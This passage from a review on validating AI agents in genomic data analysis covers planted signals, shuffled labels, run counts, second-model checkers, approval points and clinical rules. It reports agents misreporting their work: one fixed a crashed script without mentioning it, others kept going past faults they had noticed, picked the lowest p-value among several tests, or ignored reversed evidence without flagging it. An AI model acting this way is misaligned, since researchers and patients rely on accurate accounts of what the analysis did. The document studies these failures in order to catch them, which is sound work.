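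A high GIAB score may not hold for other samples. *Finding easy regions for short-read variant calling from pangenome data* reports that pipelines often have error rates below 0.5% on GIAB samples, yet two good variant callers often disagree on more than 5% of variants across a whole genome. The GIAB figure covers only reliable regions, and nobody knows where those regions are in a new patient's genome. *Small variant benchmark from a complete assembly of X and Y chromosomes* covers 94% of the X chromosome but excludes *G6PD*, a gene that clinical laboratories often test. A newer benchmark, *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, can also score errors in complex repeats and regions where reads are hard to place.

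Public truth sets pose another problem for testing agents, because a model may have seen them in training or may download them during the run. Corpas and colleagues also expect developers to tune their tools to these datasets, and recommend keeping part of each one secret until a system is evaluated. In RNA-seq, laboratories can use reference samples with well-studied differences, but there is no list of the genes that truly differ in expression between ten particular people.

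### Planted signals

When no truth set exists, a researcher can add a known effect to real data. In the RNA-seq study, the researcher could first form two groups of five, each with both patients and healthy people, which removes most of the real difference between the groups. For 200 chosen genes, a short program then discards each read from one group with a probability of one half. This halves the measured activity of those genes in that group, a log2 fold change of −1, and the rest of the table keeps its natural variation. If the pipeline reports 130 genes and 120 of them are among the 200, its precision is 92% and its recall is 60%.

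Low recall may not be the agent's fault, since five people per group are too few to detect many real changes. The test is still useful because it shows how little a negative result would mean. But an effect planted in the count table can't reveal errors in trimming or alignment, and it is usually simpler than a real one. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), which generates artificial biobanks for testing agents, acknowledges that its designers chose the mostly linear mechanisms and the biases. As a next step, it suggests implanting known effects in real biobank data, along with proteins that have no effect.

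Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, planted signals of different strengths. They fitted a linear model to each dataset and used its predictions $\hat Y$ as the signal. To make the signal account for a share $s$ of the variance in a new outcome, they added noise with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

At $s = 0.1$ the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, and at $s = 0.01$ 99 times. The agent generally became more confident that an effect existed as the signal grew, except in two datasets where the signal's direction was opposite to the one in the question. A laboratory can use such a series to find the weakest effect its agent detects.

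### Shuffled labels

If the researcher shuffles the patient and control labels, the pipeline should find nothing. There are 126 ways to split ten people into two groups of five. One is the real split, and 25 swap just one person from each group, which keeps 60% of the real difference between group averages. The other 100 are better for this test because they put three patients in one group and two in the other, which keeps only 20% of the difference. With these splits, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure should return an empty gene list in about 95% of shuffles.

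A long gene list from data with shuffled patient and control labels suggests that the analysis underestimates random variation, for instance because it treats cells rather than people as independent samples. An empty list is weaker evidence that the analysis is sound, because a pipeline that never finds anything would also pass. Shuffling also misses confounding with batch. If all the patients were in one batch and all the controls in another, the real comparison can't separate the effect of disease from the effect of batch. The shuffled groups each contain people from both batches, so the test doesn't detect this problem.

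To test an agent rather than a workflow, the researcher has to shuffle the labels before the agent sees the data. The agents in the simulated employment trial often reported effects that did not exist, although their finished programs rarely did so when run on new data. Giving the agents shuffled data would have revealed this problem, which running only the finished programs on shuffled labels would have missed.

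Rewolinski and colleagues tested the whole agent in this way. They gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and ran it 100 times on the real data and 100 times with every column shuffled. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). The team then measured the overlap between the distributions of answers for real data, $f_{\text{real}}$, and shuffled data, $f_{\text{null}}$:

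$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\bigl(f_{\text{real}}(x), f_{\text{null}}(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

An overlap of 0 means that the agent's answers on real data always differ from its answers on noise, and 1 means that they are the same. A positive conclusion passed if the average answer on real data was reliably above 50 and the overlap was below 0.2, a limit the team chose.

Five datasets passed. Five others had average answers below 50, so repeating the analysis alone would have shown that a single "yes" was a fluke. The last one, on Californian schools, failed only because of the shuffled data. Its average of 55.8 was significantly above 50, but the overlap was 0.28. A dataset on mortgage lending had a lower average, 53.5, but passed because its overlap was only 0.10. When the agent gave a strong "yes" on shuffled data, it had misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied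 on the one with the lowest p-value.

### Edits with a known effect

If the researcher reorders the rows of the sample sheet, renames the files or rearranges the genes, the analysis should still return the same 800 genes. This test catches scripts that match samples to labels by position instead of by name. The researcher can also make edits that should change the result in a predictable way. For example, swapping the words "patient" and "healthy" throughout the sample sheet should switch the sign of every log2 fold change.

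An agent whose answers hold steady under irrelevant changes to the data can still fail to respond when the evidence changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested recent Claude and GPT models on 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data. Shuffling the cells and genes changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. The study also used data edited to remove the evidence for the right answer or to support a different one. The Claude agents were right 95% of the time on the original data, but they also reacted to missing evidence and followed reversed evidence in only 41% of cases.

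The agents got 83% right with no data, so they could often answer from memory. In one run, an agent had to name the gene that marks a type of blood-vessel cell. It noticed that *PECAM1* was missing from the dataset but chose it anyway as "the only option left". The multiple-choice format encouraged this, and a scientist might also distrust data that contradict known biology. However, most of the agents that ignored reversed evidence never mentioned a conflict.

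On ten questions about genes, replacing gene names with codes raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%, while accuracy on the original data barely changed. A laboratory could give the agent coded gene names for the statistical test and restore the real names before pathway enrichment. Quality control would have to come first, because checks such as the one for *XIST* need real names.

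One test is to give the agent deliberately corrupted inputs, which should stop the run. Corpas and colleagues describe a drug-response tool in ClawBio, a library of genomic tools for agents, that received an empty file and returned "all-normal" results, including recommended doses for 51 drugs. After a computational biologist reported this, the developers changed the tool to stop with an error. Fa and colleagues found that agents can also notice a fault and carry on, so the test should require the agent to stop and name the problem. The test covers only the faults that somebody thought to plant.

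### Repeats, alternative choices and reanalysis

Repeated runs reveal choices the agent makes inconsistently but not errors it makes every time. The number of runs needed depends on how clear the answer is. Rewolinski and colleagues found that their verdict on most datasets settled within five runs, while three borderline datasets needed far more. Asking the agent how sure it was did not work as a substitute. Its predictions of how often other runs would give a higher answer correlated only moderately with the actual frequency on real data (0.34) and only weakly on shuffled data (0.18).

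Repeating an analysis with other defensible choices tests whether a finding depends on one of them. For the RNA-seq study, two annotations, two statistical programs and a model with or without sex as a covariate give eight analyses. The researcher should list them before seeing any results. If "immune signalling" is significant in all eight, these choices do not explain it. If it is significant in only three, the researcher should report that in the paper. An error in the sample sheet would affect all eight analyses, so comparing them may not reveal it.

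Independent reanalysis changes more of the pipeline at once. Another analyst, without seeing the first analysis, could start from the FASTQ files and use HISAT2 and featureCounts, which counts the reads overlapping each gene. This can reveal bugs and unsuitable settings shared by the alternative choices. When the two analyses disagree, somebody has to find out why, since either could be wrong. Comparisons also need a sensible tolerance. Dong reran code to check reported values and missed four faults where the true value was close to zero, because the comparison allowed a fixed absolute difference.

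### How many test runs a claim needs

If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 30 runs this gives 9.5%. An agent with no failures in 30 tests could therefore still get about one analysis in ten wrong.

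| To show that the failure rate is below | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Running the agent three times on each of ten datasets gives fewer than 30 independent tests. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model examined 24 clinical prediction models with planted flaws, three times each, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the study contained only 24 independent tests. The 95% interval for the detection rate was therefore 80% to 99%, whereas 72 independent runs would have put the lower end at about 88%.

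The correction is the same as for cells from one person. With $m$ runs per dataset and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs on the same dataset, $N$ runs are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten datasets, three runs each and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the 30 runs are worth 15, and a clean record rules out only failure rates above about 18%. If runs on the same dataset always agree, the limit rises to 26%. A laboratory should therefore spend its budget on more datasets before it pays for more repeats.

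Each test also needs a known answer, or nobody can tell whether the run failed. The answer can come from truth sets, planted signals or old analyses that experts have checked thoroughly. If the model, harness or instructions change, the count of test runs starts again from zero.

The result applies only to data like the test data, so fifty-nine clean runs on human blood are weak evidence that the agent will analyze a plant genome correctly. Corpas and colleagues warn that current agents will apply a variant caller developed for short reads to long ones, or a cell classifier trained on healthy tissue to diseased tissue, and finish without flagging the mismatch.

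For a single study, freezing the workflow and testing it usually takes less work than measuring the agent's failure rate. The failure rate matters when a laboratory wants to accept new analyses with little review.

### A second model as checker

Agents nearly always check their own work, but a check that finds no error is weak evidence that the work is correct. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined ten agents on general command-line tasks. The agents' checks detected 61% of wrong solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when it found none, the solution was right only 52% of the time. The second figure is low partly because most first attempts were wrong. If an agent's first attempts were right 90% of the time, about 95% of the solutions that passed the same checks would be right.

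A different model may notice errors that the first one misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested models as reviewers of 30 documents and pieces of code, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The gain may have come from the second model's ability rather than from combining two models, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair. Cheaper reviewers from another company did no better than the original model.

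Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors. Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so using two companies' best models does not guarantee independent checks.

Dong's study gives the best measurements for scientific work. A GPT-5.6 model reviewed code that a small Claude model had written. In one reading, it flagged 62% of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones. Over eight readings, it flagged 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones at least once. When the request described the whole problem and not just the step under review, the reviewer flagged 88% of faulty programs but also 69% of correct ones.

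If 100 of 1,000 analyses are wrong, the reviewer at these rates would flag 62 of them in one reading, along with 178 sound analyses. Somebody would have to investigate all 240 warnings. About 5% of the analyses that passed would still be wrong, compared with 10% at the start.

However, some false alarms are useful. The same reviewer flagged 12 of Dong's 74 supposedly clean reports, and in eight of them it had found real mistakes in how Dong built the test. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a similar result. The pipeline's automatic checks and model reviewer together stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. The reviewer also rejected many changes without planted defects, but most of its objections identified real weaknesses in the code or its tests.

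Models and ordinary programs catch different faults. The model in Dong's study flagged 23 of the 25 wrong values that appeared consistently in every file, mostly by working out the result itself. On tables of physical measurements, a program written from the data's documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables and the model flagged 65. The model missed every table with duplicated rows or a shuffled outcome column, because finding these faults requires comparing many rows. Together, the program and the model flagged 112 of the faulty tables and wrongly flagged 4 of 140 clean ones.

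A program is a better checker than a model when a fixed rule can decide whether a result is correct. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program judged all 504 test cases correctly, while two model-based judges with the same evidence got 458 and 385 right. The program's perfect score is expected, because it was built to check for the kind of faults that were planted. The judges' errors included 26 cases where a judge calculated the size of a difference correctly but gave it the wrong sign.

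A checker's accuracy also depends on its instructions and evidence. *trajectory-judge* (2026) used one small model in two ways. When the model judged a run by its outcome, it flagged 45% of silent faults and 33% of clean runs. When it had to check every step, it flagged 77% of silent faults and none of 100 clean runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Telling the checker what answer to expect can also make its judgments worse. In Zhang and Li's experiment, judges who had the published answer usually gave higher marks to runs that ignored the edited data. Asking them to grade whether the answer followed from the data mostly corrected this.

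There is less evidence from omics, and much of it concerns written claims rather than code. *GeneAgent* describes an agent that names the function of a group of genes and checks its claims against biological databases. Its checker supported 84% of 15,903 claims and refuted 8%, but these figures are the checker's own verdicts and don't measure how often it was right. In *BIOGEN*, which interprets gene activity in drug-resistant bacteria, 10% of outputs could not be traced to a real database entry or paper when the model worked from memory. Looking up the sources reduced this to zero, so adding critic models could not lower it further.

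*scicode-lint* (2026) searched published scientific Python code for errors in method, such as training on test data. Another model judged 62% of its warnings valid on one set of programs and 54% on a second. On the first set, it judged only 24% of the warnings in the most serious category valid.

A laboratory can't simply adopt any of these rates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates depend on the runs it evaluates, so they do not in general carry over from one agent to another. The laboratory can instead plant errors in copies of its own agent's analyses and count how many the checker finds. *E-valuator* (2025) offers a statistical method for keeping the false alarm rate below a chosen level.

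### A test procedure for the RNA-seq study

The tests below start with those that take the least effort, since shuffling labels is pointless if the count table is wrong. After any correction, the researcher should repeat every stage it could affect.

1. Check the files. Compare checksums, confirm that all ten people have complete FASTQ files, and follow the read totals from step to step. Stop if any total does not add up.
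2. Check the samples. Test the strand setting, compare recorded sex with *XIST*, and tabulate batch against group. Abandon the comparison if one batch holds all the patients and another all the healthy people, because no later test can repair that design.
3. Give the agent corrupted copies, such as a truncated FASTQ file, a sample sheet with a missing label and an annotation from the wrong release. If it delivers a gene list without stopping, a person must review every step it takes on the real data.
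4. Freeze the workflow and run it from an empty folder, then have the agent repeat the task from scratch at least twice. Stop if the frozen workflow gives a different gene list. If the new runs disagree with it, find the choice responsible and decide which option is right.
5. Reorder the samples, rename the files and swap the group names. Stop if anything changes except the signs of the fold changes after the swap.
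6. Run the workflow on 20 of the 100 balanced shuffles. About one should give any significant genes. Stop if four or more do, which would happen less than 2% of the time if the shuffles were independent. If the agent chose its model after seeing results, shuffle the labels and rerun the agent too.
7. Plant changes in 200 genes. Stop if clearly more than 5% of the reported genes are not among them. If recall is low, do not claim that any gene is unaffected by the disease.
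8. Have a capable model from another company read the code and logs step by step, without telling it the expected result. Do not continue until a person has settled every warning.
9. Run the eight alternative analyses. Drop any headline claim that depends on one of these choices, or report the dependence next to the claim.
10. Ask somebody to reanalyse the FASTQ files with other tools. Hold back the main finding if it disappears and nobody can explain why.

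The number of stages needed depends on how serious an error would be. For choosing a few genes for a cheap laboratory experiment, the first six are probably enough, since the experiment will test those genes on new data. A published claim justifies all ten. If the laboratory plans to accept the agent's work on every future dataset with only routine checks, it also needs to measure the agent's failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 5% requires testing the agent on at least 59 different datasets with known answers, with no failures. Results that affect patients must also meet clinical validation guidelines.

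## Human review and the rules for using such analyses

Tests can show that a workflow runs as intended, but not that the laboratory asked the right question. In the RNA-seq study, a gene may look more active in patients because their tissue contains more immune cells, or because the same cells have become more active. Bulk RNA-seq measures both effects together. A researcher has to decide whether estimating the combined effect is acceptable, preferably before the agent starts.

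The times below are rough estimates for a ten-sample study with a frozen workflow and a good record of the run.

| What the reviewer checks | In the RNA-seq study | Time | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and estimand | Whether to separate cell numbers from cell activity | Minutes | Code that estimates something else |
| Data selection | Excluded people, batch against group | Under an hour | Swapped labels within one sex |
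| Key choices | Annotation, strand setting, model formula | One to two hours | Defaults that the code never mentions |
| Diagnostics | Read totals, plots of how samples group | About an hour | Errors that leave the plots looking normal |
| Final claim | Whether the text goes beyond the pathway table | An hour or more | Attempts missing from the record |

Reading all the code can take far longer. One careful reading of the 42,000 lines from an average Kosmos run would take 140 hours, assuming a rate of 300 lines an hour.

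### Approval points during a run

Human reviewers need to approve some decisions before the results exist, because a reviewer who has seen an exciting gene list may be less critical of the statistical model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* (Ang, Lipovich and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring approval for an agent's changes to the study population, estimand, genome build or statistical model, for causal or clinical interpretations, and for any public release of sensitive data. Agents could run routine commands without approval.

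Whether an agent needs human approval for an action should depend on whether the action can be undone, how much an error would affect the study, and how sensitive the data are. An agent can try several ways of clustering cells without asking if it works on a copy and keeps every result. It should ask before choosing which result to base a clinical claim on.

In the RNA-seq study, the agent could stop after quality control for a researcher to approve the samples, reference files and model formula before it tests any genes. It would also stop before changing any of these and before anyone uses the findings.

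The harness should enforce these stops by comparing the current settings with the approved ones, because agents do not always report their changes. In the eye study, one agent fixed a crashed script and never mentioned it. Ang and colleagues separate technical repairs, such as installing a missing package, from scientific ones, such as changing a threshold. The line between them is not always clear, since installing a newer version of DESeq2 can alter the fold changes.

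If an agent stops too often for approval, people will probably approve its requests without reading them. A few stops may be enough, though. The harness that tuned an image-analysis pipeline prompted researchers about fewer than ten settings in each of two runs.

### How often reviewers miss errors

There is little direct evidence on how often people miss errors in an agent's bioinformatics work. The closest result that Corpas and colleagues cite is a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed cases with GPT-4 or with conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources, which was not a significant difference, but GPT-4 alone scored substantially higher than the doctors. A person using a capable model can therefore do worse than the model alone. However, the trial used an old model and did not test whether people notice mistakes in long reports.

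Fluent or lengthy output could plausibly hide errors, but this evidence does not support a numerical estimate of the effect. Ang and colleagues warn that experts can overlook coding errors or approve familiar but unsuitable methods. They want researchers to record how long review takes, how often reviewers disagree or overrule the agent, and which errors they catch.

A laboratory could measure how well its reviewers detect errors by planting one error in each of 20 old analyses and mixing these with clean ones. A reviewer who finds 14 of the errors has a detection rate of 70%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 85%. The laboratory could also test whether report length affects detection by giving some reviewers a two-page report and others a thirty-page report on the same analysis.

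### Four proposals from 2026

*Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* (Auslander, *PLOS Computational Biology*, October 2026) is the strictest of the recent proposals and would reduce an agent to little more than a coding assistant. Auslander wants researchers to choose the statistical test before the analysis, verify every line of AI-written code, and use such code only if they could have worked out the algorithm themselves. Under these rules, AI may help debug the code for a figure but may not produce the figure directly.

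Corpas and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of who should run analyses. They hope that biologists with little programming experience will use agents with a library of tested tools, and they consider knowledge of the biology indispensable. Their demands rise over three tiers:

- For exploratory research, developers test each tool with broken inputs, and the researcher reviews all outputs.
- For publishable analyses, developers also report performance on public reference data, with confidence intervals and known failures.
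- For clinical use, they add tests at independent sites, fixed software versions, a full audit trail and regulatory review.

Corpas and co-authors still place CellAtria, AutoBA, Bio-Copilot and ClawBio in the exploratory tier. Corpas created ClawBio, so its low rating is not self-serving.

Pham and Hy grade the evidence for a particular use of a system, not for the system as a whole. From lowest to highest, the grades are an illustration (V0), a demonstrated run (V1), a computation that others can replay (V2), a scientific evaluation (V3) and a new experiment that tests the agent's own prediction (V4). Only seven of the 109 systems they mapped reached V4. Even V4 covers only the claim that the experiment tested. For example, confirming the shape of a designed protein does not show that the protein works as a drug.

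Ang and colleagues propose five gates, for execution, study design, statistical inference, biological support and evidence from outside the original analysis. Failing a gate limits what the agent may claim but need not stop all work. For instance, if disease status coincides with batch, the agent could still describe the data but not report an effect of the disease.

All four proposals keep people responsible and call for analyses that others can inspect. Three make the checks stricter when the consequences are more serious, whereas Auslander applies most of the rules to all research. Some of the demands are better supported than others.

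| Demand | Who makes it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the main statistical analysis in advance | Auslander, Corpas, Ang | Good: simulations show far fewer false positives |
| Test with broken inputs | Corpas, Pham and Hy | Good: such a test exposed ClawBio's "all-normal" reports |
| Keep logs of the run | Corpas, Pham and Hy, Ang | Some: logs helped a model find planted faults |
| Require approval of major decisions | Pham and Hy, Ang | Mostly judgement |
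| Read every line of code | Auslander | Mostly judgement |

Reading the code would have exposed the wrong model formula in the eye study. But the developer of RustQC reached matching results by comparing outputs on real data instead of reading every line. That approach works when a trusted older program exists, but a new analysis rarely has one. Reading the short statistical script for a new analysis therefore seems well worth the time, even if nobody reads the thousands of lines around it.

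None of the four papers tests whether following its full set of rules reduces wrong findings. Ang and colleagues call their reporting scheme a testable hypothesis. They suggest a pilot that gives the same tasks, with known defects, to a fixed workflow, an AI adviser and an autonomous agent.

### Rules for clinical sequencing

Clinical laboratories already work under stricter rules. *Standards and Guidelines for Validating Next-Generation Sequencing Bioinformatics Pipelines* (Roy, Coldren and colleagues, 2018) makes 17 recommendations, written for two US professional bodies, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the College of American Pathologists (CAP). AMP still listed the document among its recent guidelines in 2026, but it states on its *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Reports* page that these guidelines do not establish a standard of care. The binding requirements come from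 CLIA, the US rules for clinical laboratories. Accreditors such as CAP add their own.

The 2018 guideline covers the analysis of DNA variants up to 21 base pairs long, from raw reads to the list of variants. It does not cover gene expression, so it does not apply to the RNA-seq study, although many of its principles would.

Roy and colleagues want a laboratory to finish developing its pipeline, lock the settings and software versions, and only then validate it. The validation must include human samples processed from start to finish, with simulated data only as a supplement. If the results lead to a modification, the laboratory has to validate again. For patient care, it is unacceptable to change even one line of code without appropriate revalidation, or to validate on one server and then move to a differently configured one.

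The laboratory must also validate any part of the pipeline that an outside company runs, which would presumably include a hosted language model that makes decisions during the analysis. A laboratory can hardly meet these requirements if an agent writes a new pipeline for every patient, but it could if the agent wrote the workflow once and the laboratory then froze and validated it.

These rules also rest largely on judgement. The panel started with 15,003 articles and ended with 14 usable validation studies, whose methods differed so much that it settled its recommendations by majority vote. But the rules have years of clinical practice behind them, unlike the 2026 proposals.

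Corpas and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have frameworks for clinical software with fixed logic, but that these are a poor fit for an agent that chooses its steps anew each time. For evidence about drugs, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 bases the scrutiny of an AI model on how much the model influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The EMA's 2024 reflection paper does not accept models that keep learning during a late-stage trial. Both documents address AI models in general, not agents that write their own analyses.

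### When the model behind an agent changes

If a model only helped write a workflow that is now frozen, replacing the model does not change the patient's test, and the laboratory does not need to revalidate until it lets the new model edit the code. If the model chooses settings or interprets variants during each analysis, it is part of the pipeline, so the laboratory needs to revalidate when the model version changes.

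Ang and colleagues propose repeating the relevant checks after a change to the data, reference files, main method, statistical model or claim. They do not list updates to the language model, which seems to be a gap, because a new model might make the same choices on the current dataset but different ones on the next.

*An ISO-certified genomics workflow for identification and surveillance of antimicrobial resistance* describes the abritAMR pipeline, whose developers run only a standard test suite after minor patches, such as corrected typing errors, but fully re-verify the pipeline after changes that may affect its core logic. For an AI agent, a new language model should count as a change to core logic, since the laboratory cannot inspect what the provider altered. *Recommendations for whole genome sequencing in diagnostics for rare diseases* calls for validation periodically and at relevant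 new releases. Periodic tests matter more with hosted models, which may change without the laboratory noticing.

The Association for Molecular Pathology's *Use of In silico Approaches for Next Generation Sequencing Bioinformatic Pipeline Validation* allows simulated samples for testing minor updates. Simulated samples would be better suited to testing a small correction to a frozen workflow than to testing a new AI model, which could respond differently to faults missing from the simulation.

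The FDA lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices seek advance approval for specified changes and a plan for testing them. A laboratory could similarly decide beforehand which tests a new model must pass. Remeasuring the agent's failure rate for every model release would still be expensive, which is another reason to freeze the workflow.

### Disclosure and patient data

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which require authors to disclose their use of AI and do not allow AI to be listed as an author. The International Society for Computational Biology applies its *Acceptable Use of Large Language Models Policy* to submitted research and expects to revise it as the technology changes.

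Readers learn little about an agent's analysis if a paper only names the model. In an earlier paper, *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics*, Ang's team asks authors to report how they used the model, what information they gave it, how they verified the output, and whether they accepted, revised or rejected it. Pham and Hy would also have authors report failures, repairs and approval points. For the RNA-seq study, the authors might report that the agent fitted 14 statistical models, that a researcher approved the formula after seeing only the quality reports, and that the same researcher excluded one sample.

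Researchers need to protect patient data before the agent starts. Auslander would keep raw sequences, clinical records and other identifiable data out of public or third-party models unless the institution explicitly authorises it. Sharing unpublished results or code with a model requires collaborators' permission. Low-risk questions, such as which package to use, need no such approval. Researchers who obtain human genomes from controlled archives have usually signed an agreement not to share the data.

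An agent can break these rules by accident, because the harness returns the printed output of each command to the model. If the model runs on a company's servers, printing the first lines of a sample sheet may send patients' names and diagnoses there. Even with the names removed, human RNA-seq reads contain genetic variants that can identify a person.

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, though this may mean using a weaker one. Or it can have an outside model write the workflow using artificial files with the same columns as the real ones, then run the frozen workflow on the real data without the model. But the model then has no access to the faults in the real data, and handling them is often the hardest part of the analysis.

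### Lighter review for exploratory work

Full review of every exploratory analysis would remove much of the benefit of using agents. Pham and Hy would allow broader automation in exploratory work, and Corpas and colleagues tolerate false positives if the researcher catches them during interpretation. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) similarly match verification effort to risk in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*. If the next step is a cheap experiment on new samples, it may well test the result better than another day of reading code.

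Exploratory results can need careful review because laboratories use them to choose experiments. Suppose 20% of an agent's candidate genes are real, and two days of review would raise this to 40%. To confirm two genes, the laboratory would need to test about ten candidates without the review and five with it. If it tests one gene a week, the review saves nearly five weeks. If one experiment can test 500 genes at once, the review may save no time. The time and money needed for the next step are therefore a better guide to how much review a result needs than the label "exploratory".

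Later experiments cannot correct every mistake. If the agent wrongly drops a gene, nobody will test that gene. If the agent confuses two gene tags, as can happen with the renumbered yeast genome, the laboratory may experiment on the wrong gene and conclude that the original idea was false. Checking sample labels, reference versions and batches takes little time, so it is worth doing even for the most speculative analysis.
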